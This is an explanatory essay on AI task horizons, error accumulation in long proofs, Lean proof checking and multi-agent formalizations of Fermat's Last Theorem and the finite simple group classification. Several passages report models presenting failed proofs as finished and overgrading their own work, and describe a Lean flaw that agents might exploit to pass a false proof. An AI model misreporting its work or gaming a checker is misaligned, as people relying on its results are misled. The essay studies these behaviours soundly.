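Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR's chart and forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real work. He compared models' horizons at 80% success on tasks inside Google and OpenAI with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The internal horizons, as Faisal reports them, were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment. The estimates were 41 times Google's internal horizon and 33 times OpenAI's.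 Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted.

Similarly, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. It said some parts of the work were becoming automated but humans remained involved.

One of the three objections Naam answers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, and he did convert his long horizons from other benchmarks instead of using METR measurements. The OpenAI success rate avoids this problem because it is directly comparable with METR's 50% figure, and the shortfall is still more than tenfold.

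Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his data. Outsiders cannot settle this. METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

The third is that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. This would distort the 80% horizon in particular. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. The 80% horizon could shrink to minutes while the 50% horizon changed much less. Impossible tasks may explain part of Naam's most dramatic numbers, but they do not explain the whole gap, because removing 15% of the tasks would raise OpenAI's 46% only to 54% and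 its 50% horizon only to three or four hours.

If task horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks but grow as fast, even a tenfold shortfall would delay the extrapolation by only about a year at the growth rate METR reports. Slower growth on real work would be a much more serious problem, but Naam's evidence for it covers about four months, little more than one doubling time on METR's chart. METR and its critics largely agree that benchmark horizons overstate what models do in ordinary jobs, but they still dispute the growth rate.

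Both kinds of measurement apply to parts of a mathematician's work. Proving a lemma that has already been stated resembles a METR task, because the goal is exact and a program can check the result. Deciding which lemma to state is more like the work that OpenAI's researchers assign, where the request may be wrong.

### Does a program that lasts decades have a length?

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems counts as 1,000 one-hour tasks, since 1,000 people could finish them in an hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

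Only some of the work that led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had to be done in order. Frey, Ribet, Mazur, Langlands and Tunnell all contributed essential pieces, and some of them were not working on Fermat's problem. Wiles began because Ribet had finished, and Ribet needed Serre's precise version of Frey's idea, but other pieces could have come in any order. One could define the length of such a program as the time taken by its longest chain of dependent steps, ignoring work that people could do in parallel. That would be closer to what METR means by length than total labor is, but nobody has measured such a chain, and its length would change whenever someone found a shorter route.

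The human time also depends on what is already known when the work starts. Wiles started from the literature of 1986 and took about 14,000 hours to reach his first version of the proof. Nobody succeeded with only the mathematics of Fermat's day, so METR's method would give no time for that starting point. A mathematician today could read the published proof and reconstruct the argument in a small fraction of Wiles's time. METR avoids this problem by giving every participant the same instructions and choosing tasks that need little outside context. A research program produces much of its own context, so the human time needed for the remaining work shrinks as the program advances.

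There is also nothing to average, because METR wants several successful attempts at each task and a research program normally succeeds only once. Applied to Fermat's Last Theorem, METR's rule would discard every failed attempt and leave Wiles's time as the only measurement. Correcting for the failures, as ErnestScribbler did for software, would raise that figure by an amount nobody can estimate. A program can also include years with no work on the problem. Litt waited eight years for a missing theorem, and extra effort in 2017 would not have shortened the wait unless he had proved the theorem himself.

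The last row of the extrapolation therefore describes one well-posed task that would take one person seven years, and most research programs are not like that. A model with a much shorter horizon could finish a program if people or other agents divided the work into pieces of a few hours each, or if there were a short route that everyone had missed. A model with a 14,000-hour horizon on software might still never think of writing down Frey's curve.

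## Why do long chains of reasoning fail, and what keeps errors from piling up?

A task horizon measures how often an agent finishes tasks of a given length, but not why it fails at longer ones. One explanation is that errors accumulate, a problem that worried Litt and Riehl in 2025. Simple arithmetic shows how serious this problem is and how much of it a good checker removes.

### One wrong step in a hundred

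Suppose a proof has n steps, each independently correct with probability p. The whole proof is then correct with probability pⁿ. A writer who gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step proof without error 37% of the time and a 500-step proof 0.7% of the time. For an even chance of success, the error rate per step must be about (ln 2)/n, or 0.69/n. For a 10,000-step proof, that is about one error per 14,400 steps.

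Now suppose that a checker examines each step before the next one begins, and the writer tries again whenever the checker rejects a step. Let e be the probability that an attempt is wrong, and m the probability that the checker passes a wrong attempt. An attempt is right with probability 1 − e, and wrong but accepted with probability em. In the remaining cases the checker catches the error and the writer starts the step again, so those attempts leave no trace in the proof. The probability that an accepted step is wrong is therefore

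em / ((1 − e) + em)

If a step is wrong with probability e = 0.1, and a checker accepts every correct step but misses a wrong one with probability m = 0.01, then retrying rejected steps until one passes leaves 0.11% of accepted steps wrong. A chain of 100 such steps is correct 89% of the time, compared with 0.003% without checking. This adds little writing, because each step takes an average of 1/((1 − e) + em), or 1.11, attempts.

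| Wrong attempts (e) | Errors the checker misses (m) | Accepted steps that are wrong | 100-step chain holds | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no checker | 10% | 0.003% | 1 |
| 1% | no checker | 1% | 37% | 1 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.11% | 89% | 1.11 |
| 90% | 1% | 8.3% | 0.02% | 9.2 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 91% | 10 |

The last two rows show that a very good checker can make up for a very bad writer. A model that gets nine steps in ten wrong can produce a reliable 100-step proof, with ten times as much writing, if its checker misses only one error in 10,000. A checker that misses one in 100 is not good enough for such a writer, because it has to check so many wrong attempts.

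Checkers also reject correct steps. If this one rejected half of them, the error rate in the 89% example would double to 0.22%, and the whole chain would be correct 80% of the time, a much smaller loss than missed errors cause.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that a writer who fails at a step may succeed on the next try. Riehl's chatbots, which all made the same mistake about idempotents, suggest that this is sometimes false. If a model has learned something false that makes it get a step wrong on every attempt, e is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 1 that the accepted step is wrong. A checker that misses one error in 100 will accept a wrong version after about 100 attempts. If 1% of steps are of this kind, a 100-step chain is correct at most 37% of the time, as if nobody had checked it. Retrying also tends to select the errors that the checker is least able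 to detect.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Nvidia's olympiad system, for example, required 16 favorable judgments. If each judgment independently passed a wrong proof 30% of the time, all 16 would pass it about four times in a billion. If all 16 shared one blind spot, they would still pass it 30% of the time. AI judges do seem to have a relevant bias. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does in its own work, and found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

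A chain of true steps can also fail to reach the theorem. The formula pⁿ gives only the chance that every step is correct. METR (2026) saw failures of direction when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. Checking each action for errors would not have caught these poor choices.

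The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect because it treats every error as fatal. The first version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap, which he and Taylor repaired without rebuilding the rest. An agent that returns to earlier work can do the same, so its chance of success depends on how well it finds and repairs mistakes as well as how often it makes them.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

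If a task is a chain of steps that an agent must get right one after another, its success rate should fall predictably as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tested this against METR's first set of results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

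The model fits only one number per agent, and it matched the 2025 data about as well as METR's curve, which fits two. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, because the probabilities of success on three stretches at 80% each multiply to about 50%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | | | 0.32 |
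| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.09 |

Ord thought the 2025 figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise. The gap then widened. The GPT-5 figures, which tdko (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, give a little over half the predicted ratio, and the Opus 4.6 figures give under a third. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours and about one hour, were further off, but they contained a curve-fitting error that METR later corrected.

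Some of the shortfall comes from the way METR fits its curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fit is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. That brings the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon back to about a quarter. The original failures were real, though, and the half-life model doesn't fit them well either, since it predicts that an agent with a 12-hour half-life will fail a five-minute task only about once in 200 attempts.

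In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. This curve gives the chance of finishing a task of length t as 2 to the power −(t/h)ᵏ, where h is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for people was 0.37. A k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% one, which is much closer to recent figures than a constant rate's prediction.

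The curve cannot show that agents grow steadier as they work, though that would be good news for long projects. Suppose an agent's success rate has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, yet its 50% horizon across all the tasks is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The overall success rate falls quickly at short lengths because of the tasks with the one-hour half-life, then slowly at greater lengths, where most of the successes come from the other tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

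*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved a general version. If the 80% horizon on METR's fitted curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, could have produced the curve. Failure rates that rise during each task could have produced the same curve. A low ratio is therefore good evidence that tasks of equal human length differ greatly in difficulty for AI, but it is no evidence about how the failure rate changes during a task.

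Zhao notes that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task in METR's data, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the expected figure would be about 60%.

Zhao used this agreement to estimate how failure rates change within tasks. If the rate is constant and an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its chance of succeeding twice in a row is p², the same as its chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. Its two-attempt horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding twice, should then be half its ordinary 50% horizon. If the two-attempt horizon is longer than that, the failure rate rises during a task, and if it is shorter, the rate falls. For the strongest models, Zhao's median estimates imply a two-attempt horizon of about 76% of the ordinary one on METR's first task suite and 70% on version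 1.1.

No model showed a clear decline in its failure rate, and the five strongest models in the first suite all showed a rise. The result was weaker on version 1.1. When Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault, three of five models showed a rise. When he kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of ten models showed a rise.

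Even a solid result could mean either that errors compound as an agent works or that tasks taking people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI. Telling these apart requires tests of the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite does not include.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also reports that the risk of failure accelerates. In one test, performance collapsed within as few as 16 self-directed steps. Its other figures illustrate how averages can mislead. Mean reliability per step was 0.61, which compounds to a success rate of only 2% over eight steps, but the study projects 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100. An average over reliable and unreliable agents would fall about this slowly, even though no single agent followed such a curve.

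The choice of curve hardly affects estimates near the horizon, but it makes a large difference for tasks as long as a research program. The table below starts from METR's November figure of 27 hours and shows the chance of completing much longer tasks under each curve. The last row uses the slope METR measured for Opus 4.6.

| Curve | One work month (167 hours) | One work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
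| constant failure rate | 1.4% | 5 × 10⁻²¹% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 13% | 0.01% |
| METR's curve | 26% | 8% |

None of METR's tasks in version 1.1 took longer than 30 hours, so the data cannot show which of these rows is right. If the 8% is right, the value of repeated attempts depends on how much tasks differ. If the agent had an 8% chance on every year-long task, twelve independent attempts at one task would give a 63% chance of at least one success. If it reliably completes 8% of such tasks and never completes the others, repeating an attempt would gain nothing, and choosing the right problem would matter much more than persistence.

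### How the failures look up close

Success rates don't show how models go wrong, so researchers have studied this by reading the models' work. Early in 2025 the most striking failure was a confident false proof. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, with four attempts at each, and had experienced judges grade the proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Students usually know when they can't solve a problem, but these models presented their failed attempts as finished solutions. When the researchers asked two of the models to grade the proofs, the scores were up to 20 times too high. In the formula above, m was close to 1, so letting the models check themselves would have helped very little.

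Four months later, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the IMO, which made those percentages out of date. Hong's test suggests that AI systems remained poor at grading their own answers for longer in work that has no marking scheme.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested where models' reasoning breaks down, using puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. Models did well on small puzzles but solved none beyond a certain size, even when the researchers gave them the solution method.

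In failed attempts, models often settled early on a wrong answer and used their remaining tokens on it. Their reasoning also grew longer as the puzzles grew harder, but only up to a point. After that it became shorter, even though the models had tokens left.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as first author, attributed the models' failures to the test. Writing out every move for the larger towers took more tokens than the models had, and some puzzles in another set had no solution, yet the researchers counted the models' answers as failures. Models that wrote a short program to print the moves could handle 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves.

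Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved very large versions of the other puzzle once the impossible cases were removed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, or 255 moves, even when they could write the solution in stages, so the token limit was only part of the problem.

The reply's program is the more interesting result for mathematics. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi solution has 1,023 moves, all of which follow from one idea that a person can state in a sentence and prove by induction. An agent that finds such an idea no longer needs to get every step of a long chain right.

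In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026), Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models both the plan and the facts they needed. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps increased, partly because the context grew longer and partly because models made more mistakes when it already contained their own earlier errors. Larger models were also affected by their earlier errors. Newer models trained to reason before answering were not, and they carried out much longer tasks. Unlike METR's data, these experiments vary the length of a single task.

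New outside information helps agents recover from mistakes. METR's researchers read the records of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of their original paper, and found that newer agents adapted much better after an error, while older ones tended to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information.

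By late 2026, the failures in the strongest models had more to do with judgment. Hong reports that in Epoch AI's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. METR also found that Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. Models still settled early, as they had on the Tower of Hanoi. In research, this habit can waste months on an unpromising approach before anyone can prove that it is hopeless.

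### What Lean guarantees

Lean comes close to the ideal checker in the formula, with m practically zero. A comparatively small program called the kernel rechecks every finished proof, whether a person, a model or other software wrote it. The check doesn't depend on the writer's beliefs, so the kernel rejects a false step even if it looks natural to every model in a team. Correctness also no longer depends on the number of steps. If the kernel accepts a proof with a million steps, every step follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, the starting assumptions of every proof.

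Longer proofs then require more attempts. A writer who gets 10% of attempts right needs ten tries per step on average, so a million steps need about ten million tries. If the writer can never get a step right, the work stops, but no error enters the proof. Formal proofs are also long. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes the "de Bruijn factor", the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human one. A reader of the blog put the factor at around 1,000 for three recent formalizations in that field. Proofs this long are practical only with automated writing.

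The guarantee depends on software, which can have flaws. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits presented an apparently valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was only a few lines long. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that a text-handling function gave one result by its logical definition and another when Lean ran it as compiled code. The two results contradicted each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

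The flaw was outside the kernel. A proof could exploit it only by relying on the output of compiled code, and Lean records that reliance as an extra axiom. Listing the axioms behind the false proof would have shown a fourth entry beside the three standard ones. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

Readers of Computational Complexity disagreed about how much such flaws matter. One had heard from better-informed people that they appear only in examples built to trigger them. Another expected that a large group of unsupervised agents might find one and use it to finish a proof. That worry is reasonable, because agents that try millions of variations will keep whatever passes, just as retries select errors that fool a weak checker. The risk is much lower if someone inspects the list of axioms and runs the proof through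 a second, independently written kernel.

A more likely fault is a formal statement that does not mean what its author intended. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so someone who states Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n greater than 2, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ" has written a false statement, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. The correct version adds that a, b and c are all nonzero. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it makes a statement too easy to prove. If the conditions of a theorem contradict each other, no object satisfies them, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

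An agent working on a long project can translate a false lemma into Lean correctly, and the kernel will then reject every proof of it. The agent cannot tell from these rejections whether the lemma is false or just hard, so it may waste a lot of work unless it also looks for counterexamples or tries to prove the opposite. However, the false lemma cannot make the final theorem wrong, because any proof that depends on it remains incomplete. A lemma that is true but too weak will fail when the agent tries to use it. To trust the result of a finished Lean proof, people therefore need to read the final statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, but not the intermediate lemmas.

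That reading takes minutes for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about a newly invented kind of space depends on the definition of that space and on every definition beneath it. A mistake in any of these definitions can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it without causing an error message. Lean's libraries offer some protection for familiar objects, because many people have used their definitions and proved the expected facts about them. New definitions have no such history, so more original mathematics leaves more of the meaning for people to check.

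## How can months of work be divided into thousands of short tasks?

Checking each step keeps errors out of a long proof, but a proof of several million lines is far too long to fit in a model's context. In August 2026 Anthropic worked around this limit by having dozens of agents write separate pieces of one proof. In 11 days the agents produced the first complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

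The finished proof described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas used only in the file they appear in, and about 13 million lines of Lean. That is an average of about 440 lines and 18 small lemmas per theorem. The agents finished roughly 110 theorems an hour, so if there were 50 agents, each one finished a theorem about every 27 minutes.

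### Separating statements from proofs

Anthropic's first attempts at the theorem failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, duplicated one another's work. The team succeeded after moving the project to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now an Anthropic researcher, had designed with colleagues at Columbia.

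*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that stores each statement separately from its proofs. An agent posts a statement in Lean with a placeholder for the proof, and other agents can then import the statement and use it as though it were already proved. A proof that imports other statements, which the paper calls a proof-sketch, shows that its theorem is true if the imported statements are.

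One example on the Prove2Me platform is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The conjecture is that if you choose more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbors. Huang derived this from three lemmas about matrices. A proof-sketch on Prove2Me derives the theorem from those lemmas and a small fourth one that connects them to the cube. Each lemma is then a separate task, and an agent can prove it without opening the main theorem's file. Once all four have proofs, the platform marks the main theorem as proved. An agent that finds a lemma too hard can split it in the same way.

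Repeated splitting produces a graph in which each node is a statement that links to the statements its proof relies on. Agents can search the graph for open statements to work on. The graph must not contain loops, because if the proof of A assumed B and the proof of B assumed A, each proof would pass its own check but neither statement would be established.

Agents can also try to prove that a statement is false. In the Sensitivity project, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent posted a corrected version with the missing boundary condition, and that version completed its part of the proof. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a correction requires a new statement and new sketches for whatever relied on the old one. This rule also prevents anyone from invalidating a finished proof by changing a statement it uses.

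Dividing a large project by having everyone edit shared files, as programmers normally do, works badly in Lean. When one agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents working in the same file interfere with each other.

Proof-sketches also save time because agents can work in almost any order. Suppose a job takes W hours of total work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes C hours. N agents then need at least W/N hours and also at least C hours. With W = 10,000 and C = 20, the job takes at least 200 hours for 50 agents and 20 hours for 500, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 20. If an agent had to wait for a lemma's proof before using the lemma, C would be very large for a proof as deep as Wiles's. With proof-sketches, it only has to wait for someone to write the lemma's statement.

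### Eleven days in August

The agents followed the 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. Besides Wiles's own method, the argument needs theorems of Mazur, of Langlands and Tunnell, and of Ribet. The agents proved all of them, but only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires.

| Day | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 (August 7) | The run starts in the early hours, and agents prove the existence of special primes that Wiles's method uses. |
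| 2 | The total reaches about 2,100 theorems, including Wiles's switch between the primes 3 and 5. |
| 5 | Agents finish the part of Mazur's work that the proof needs. |
| 6 | The total passes 10,000 theorems. |
| 8 | Agents prove the central step of Ribet's argument. |
| 11 (August 17) | Agents finish the Langlands–Tunnell theorem at 11:05 a.m. and everything else by 10:01 p.m. |

The last two big pieces, Ribet's theorem and the core of Wiles's method, were still incomplete on the final evening. At 10 p.m. an agent proved the last open statement they depended on. The sketches that relied on it were already finished, so within seconds the platform marked both pieces, and then Fermat's Last Theorem, as proved.

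The agents were poor at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan gave "1–3 weeks" for the rest of Mazur's theorem. At about 3:30 that afternoon they cut this to between a few days and a week, and they proved the last part at about 9:40 p.m. On day 10, one agent took over a step in the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that another had estimated at "weeks". The new agent finished the step in two hours and 16 minutes, mainly because a proof it had written earlier contained the hard part in another form.

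Agents also underestimated how long a task would take. On day 4, an agent checked a lemma that a colleague had labeled as a few days' work and found that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. The agent found a shortcut for Frey's curve, but not for the lemma in general. The estimate for Ribet's theorem was far too high, since the agents finished it a week later. They may have been judging by how long such work takes people, but the cause is unclear from Anthropic's account. A project can still make progress with bad estimates if the agents keep taking on whatever tasks are open.

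### False statements and a wrong route

Agents usually reviewed a new statement before anyone tried to prove it, which saved them from wasting work on false lemmas.

Review caught several false statements early and others later. On day 11, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma because the agent argued one case in general terms instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone built on the lemma. On day 9, agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and finished the branch that contained it by 12:54 p.m.

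Another error was found about an hour and a half before the end. A reviewing agent had approved a lemma by canceling a multiplication from both sides of an equation, which is not always valid. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6, even though 3 and 9 are different. A second agent objected for essentially this reason. The reviewer rechecked its argument, agreed, and decided to post a correction.

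In another case, the statement may have been true but the planned proof was wrong. On day 3, an agent had assumed that the coefficients in the infinite series for certain functions would have denominators within a fixed limit. When another agent disagreed, the first worked through an example, found that the denominators grew without limit, and abandoned that approach.

These corrections came from other agents running the same model. Such reviewers can miss the same errors as the writer, but here they often caught mistakes by computing a specific case that the writer had only reasoned about. Anthropic did not publish the share of false statements that the reviewers missed, so we can't judge their reliability from the timeline.

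### What people did, and the final check

People wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other mathematics or Lean during the run. Anthropic says Peng gave occasional high-level instructions, such as a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents started from a good deal of earlier human work, including Mathlib (Lean's main library of mathematics) and a plan for the opening steps from Buzzard's project at Imperial College London. They adapted 106 files from that project and an earlier formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for a class of exponents called regular primes.

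Buzzard compiled and checked the proof himself. In a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he notes that the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. The earlier formalization covers the smaller odd primes, because every odd prime below 37 is regular. For his own project, which had £1 million over five years, Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, write a readable guide to the modern proof, and add to Mathlib.

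When the platform marked the theorem as proved, it had checked each proof only against the statements directly beneath it. That evening an agent told the team that an independent check was still to come. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. Two outside checking programs then accepted the proof, and one also confirmed that it proves exactly the intended statement.

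### Keeping the project's memory outside the models

The graph recorded the project, so the Fermat agents did not need to remember it. Anthropic says the graph was particularly helpful against the memory loss that affects models during long work. Each statement includes everything Lean needs to compile it, so if an agent stops partway through, a new agent with an empty context can start on the same statement.

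Formal statements are hard to search, so Prove2Me requires a description in ordinary language with each one. Agents are told to look for an existing theorem before posting their own. They also post partial findings and warnings in a discussion channel. The Fermat agents also kept a written plan, which contained the time estimates.

On day 6, a human reviewer remarked that the agents had not followed the usual argument for this part of the proof. Mazur published two arguments that could support it, in 1977 and 1978. About five hours after the agents finished the part, one of them reread the statements and confirmed that they had used the 1977 argument. It had to work this out from these records, much as a newcomer to the project would.

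Dividing work this way led to duplication, because the agents proved each theorem in isolation. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are copies. Isolation does not have to lead to this much copying. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a formalization of a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry as one connected library of 16 million lines.

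*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second Fermat run, which used general tools instead of Prove2Me. A lead agent split the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. The agents shared their Lean files through Git, which tracks versions of code, and used a database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents. Software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, with encouragement to keep going.

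This team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time the first team took. It used roughly two billion output tokens instead of six billion, so it was faster partly because it did less work and partly because it ran more of that work in parallel. The proof was a seventh as long, which suggests that much of the original 13 million lines was unnecessary.

The comparison can't show how much the new setup helped. The second team used a newer model, and Anthropic gave it 59 intermediate statements to aim for, the definitions used in them, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining why small teams on Prove2Me did so well. Six agents formalized a textbook there in 151,000 lines, while an earlier project on another textbook used 30,000 agents to write 130,000. The small team had both newer models and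 a better way of working together, and the data could not separate their effects.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The largest project of this kind so far is Axiom Math's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in October 2026. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

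According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians produced the formal version, about 43.1 million lines of Lean, in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors and shows the blueprint, a map of the proof's main statements, that the agents received at the start. The work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.

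| | Fermat, August | Fermat, November | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Starting point | one-line goal and earlier Lean work | 60 statements, including the goal, and 47 proved lemmas | blueprint of the whole proof |

Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with the work, though they had judged some earlier efforts much more harshly. In May 2026, Meta presented a formalization of 26 mathematics textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. Lean can't detect a statement that misrepresents its source, and the more statements a project produces, the less practical it is for people to read them all. On Prove2Me, people therefore check only the main goal, its definitions and the milestones. An agent that has not seen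 the source translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares this translation with the original.

Writing out every step also exposed mistakes in the published classification. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 more notable departures from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. According to 虎嗅网, a 1986 proof included the claim that a certain class of groups was closed, meaning that the operations in the argument never lead outside it. The agents found a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements.

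The theorem was still true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, but it needed another proof. Axiom's team found one with the help of Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. Their proof uses a new result in group theory that builds on work Solomon published in 1976.

In the Fermat run, by contrast, Buzzard saw no new mathematics. He wrote that the formalization faithfully follows the early literature and mathematically "tells us essentially nothing", because nearly every number theorist already accepted the proof. He was impressed by the scale at which AI could now formalize existing work.

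### When nobody knows the statements in advance

Both projects followed proofs that people had already written, so they show that AI systems can carry out an extremely long argument, but they did not require the systems to discover one. The agents wrote most of the 29,511 Fermat statements, but when one was false, they could assume that a true statement of roughly the same kind existed, because the published argument worked. The repair to the Unbalanced Group Theorem went further, but even there the experts could see exactly where the gap was and had good reason to think the theorem was true.

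For an unsolved problem, one false lemma may mean abandoning the whole plan. Suppose a plan relies on ten unproved lemmas, each with an independent 80% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the plan follows a correct published proof, that chance is close to 100%, apart from errors in translation. A large team can try many plans at once, but this helps only if the plans differ, and agents that have all read the same papers may keep proposing the same one.

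A graph is still useful here, because it lets agents test the most doubtful lemma first. If they disprove it on the first day, they lose a day instead of a month. The harder problem is measuring progress. An agent can always replace a theorem with a new statement that implies it but is no easier to prove, so the graph of an open problem can grow for weeks without bringing a solution any closer. A graph of Wiles's argument in late 1993 might have shown one open statement near the end of the proof, with no sign that closing it would take him about a year.

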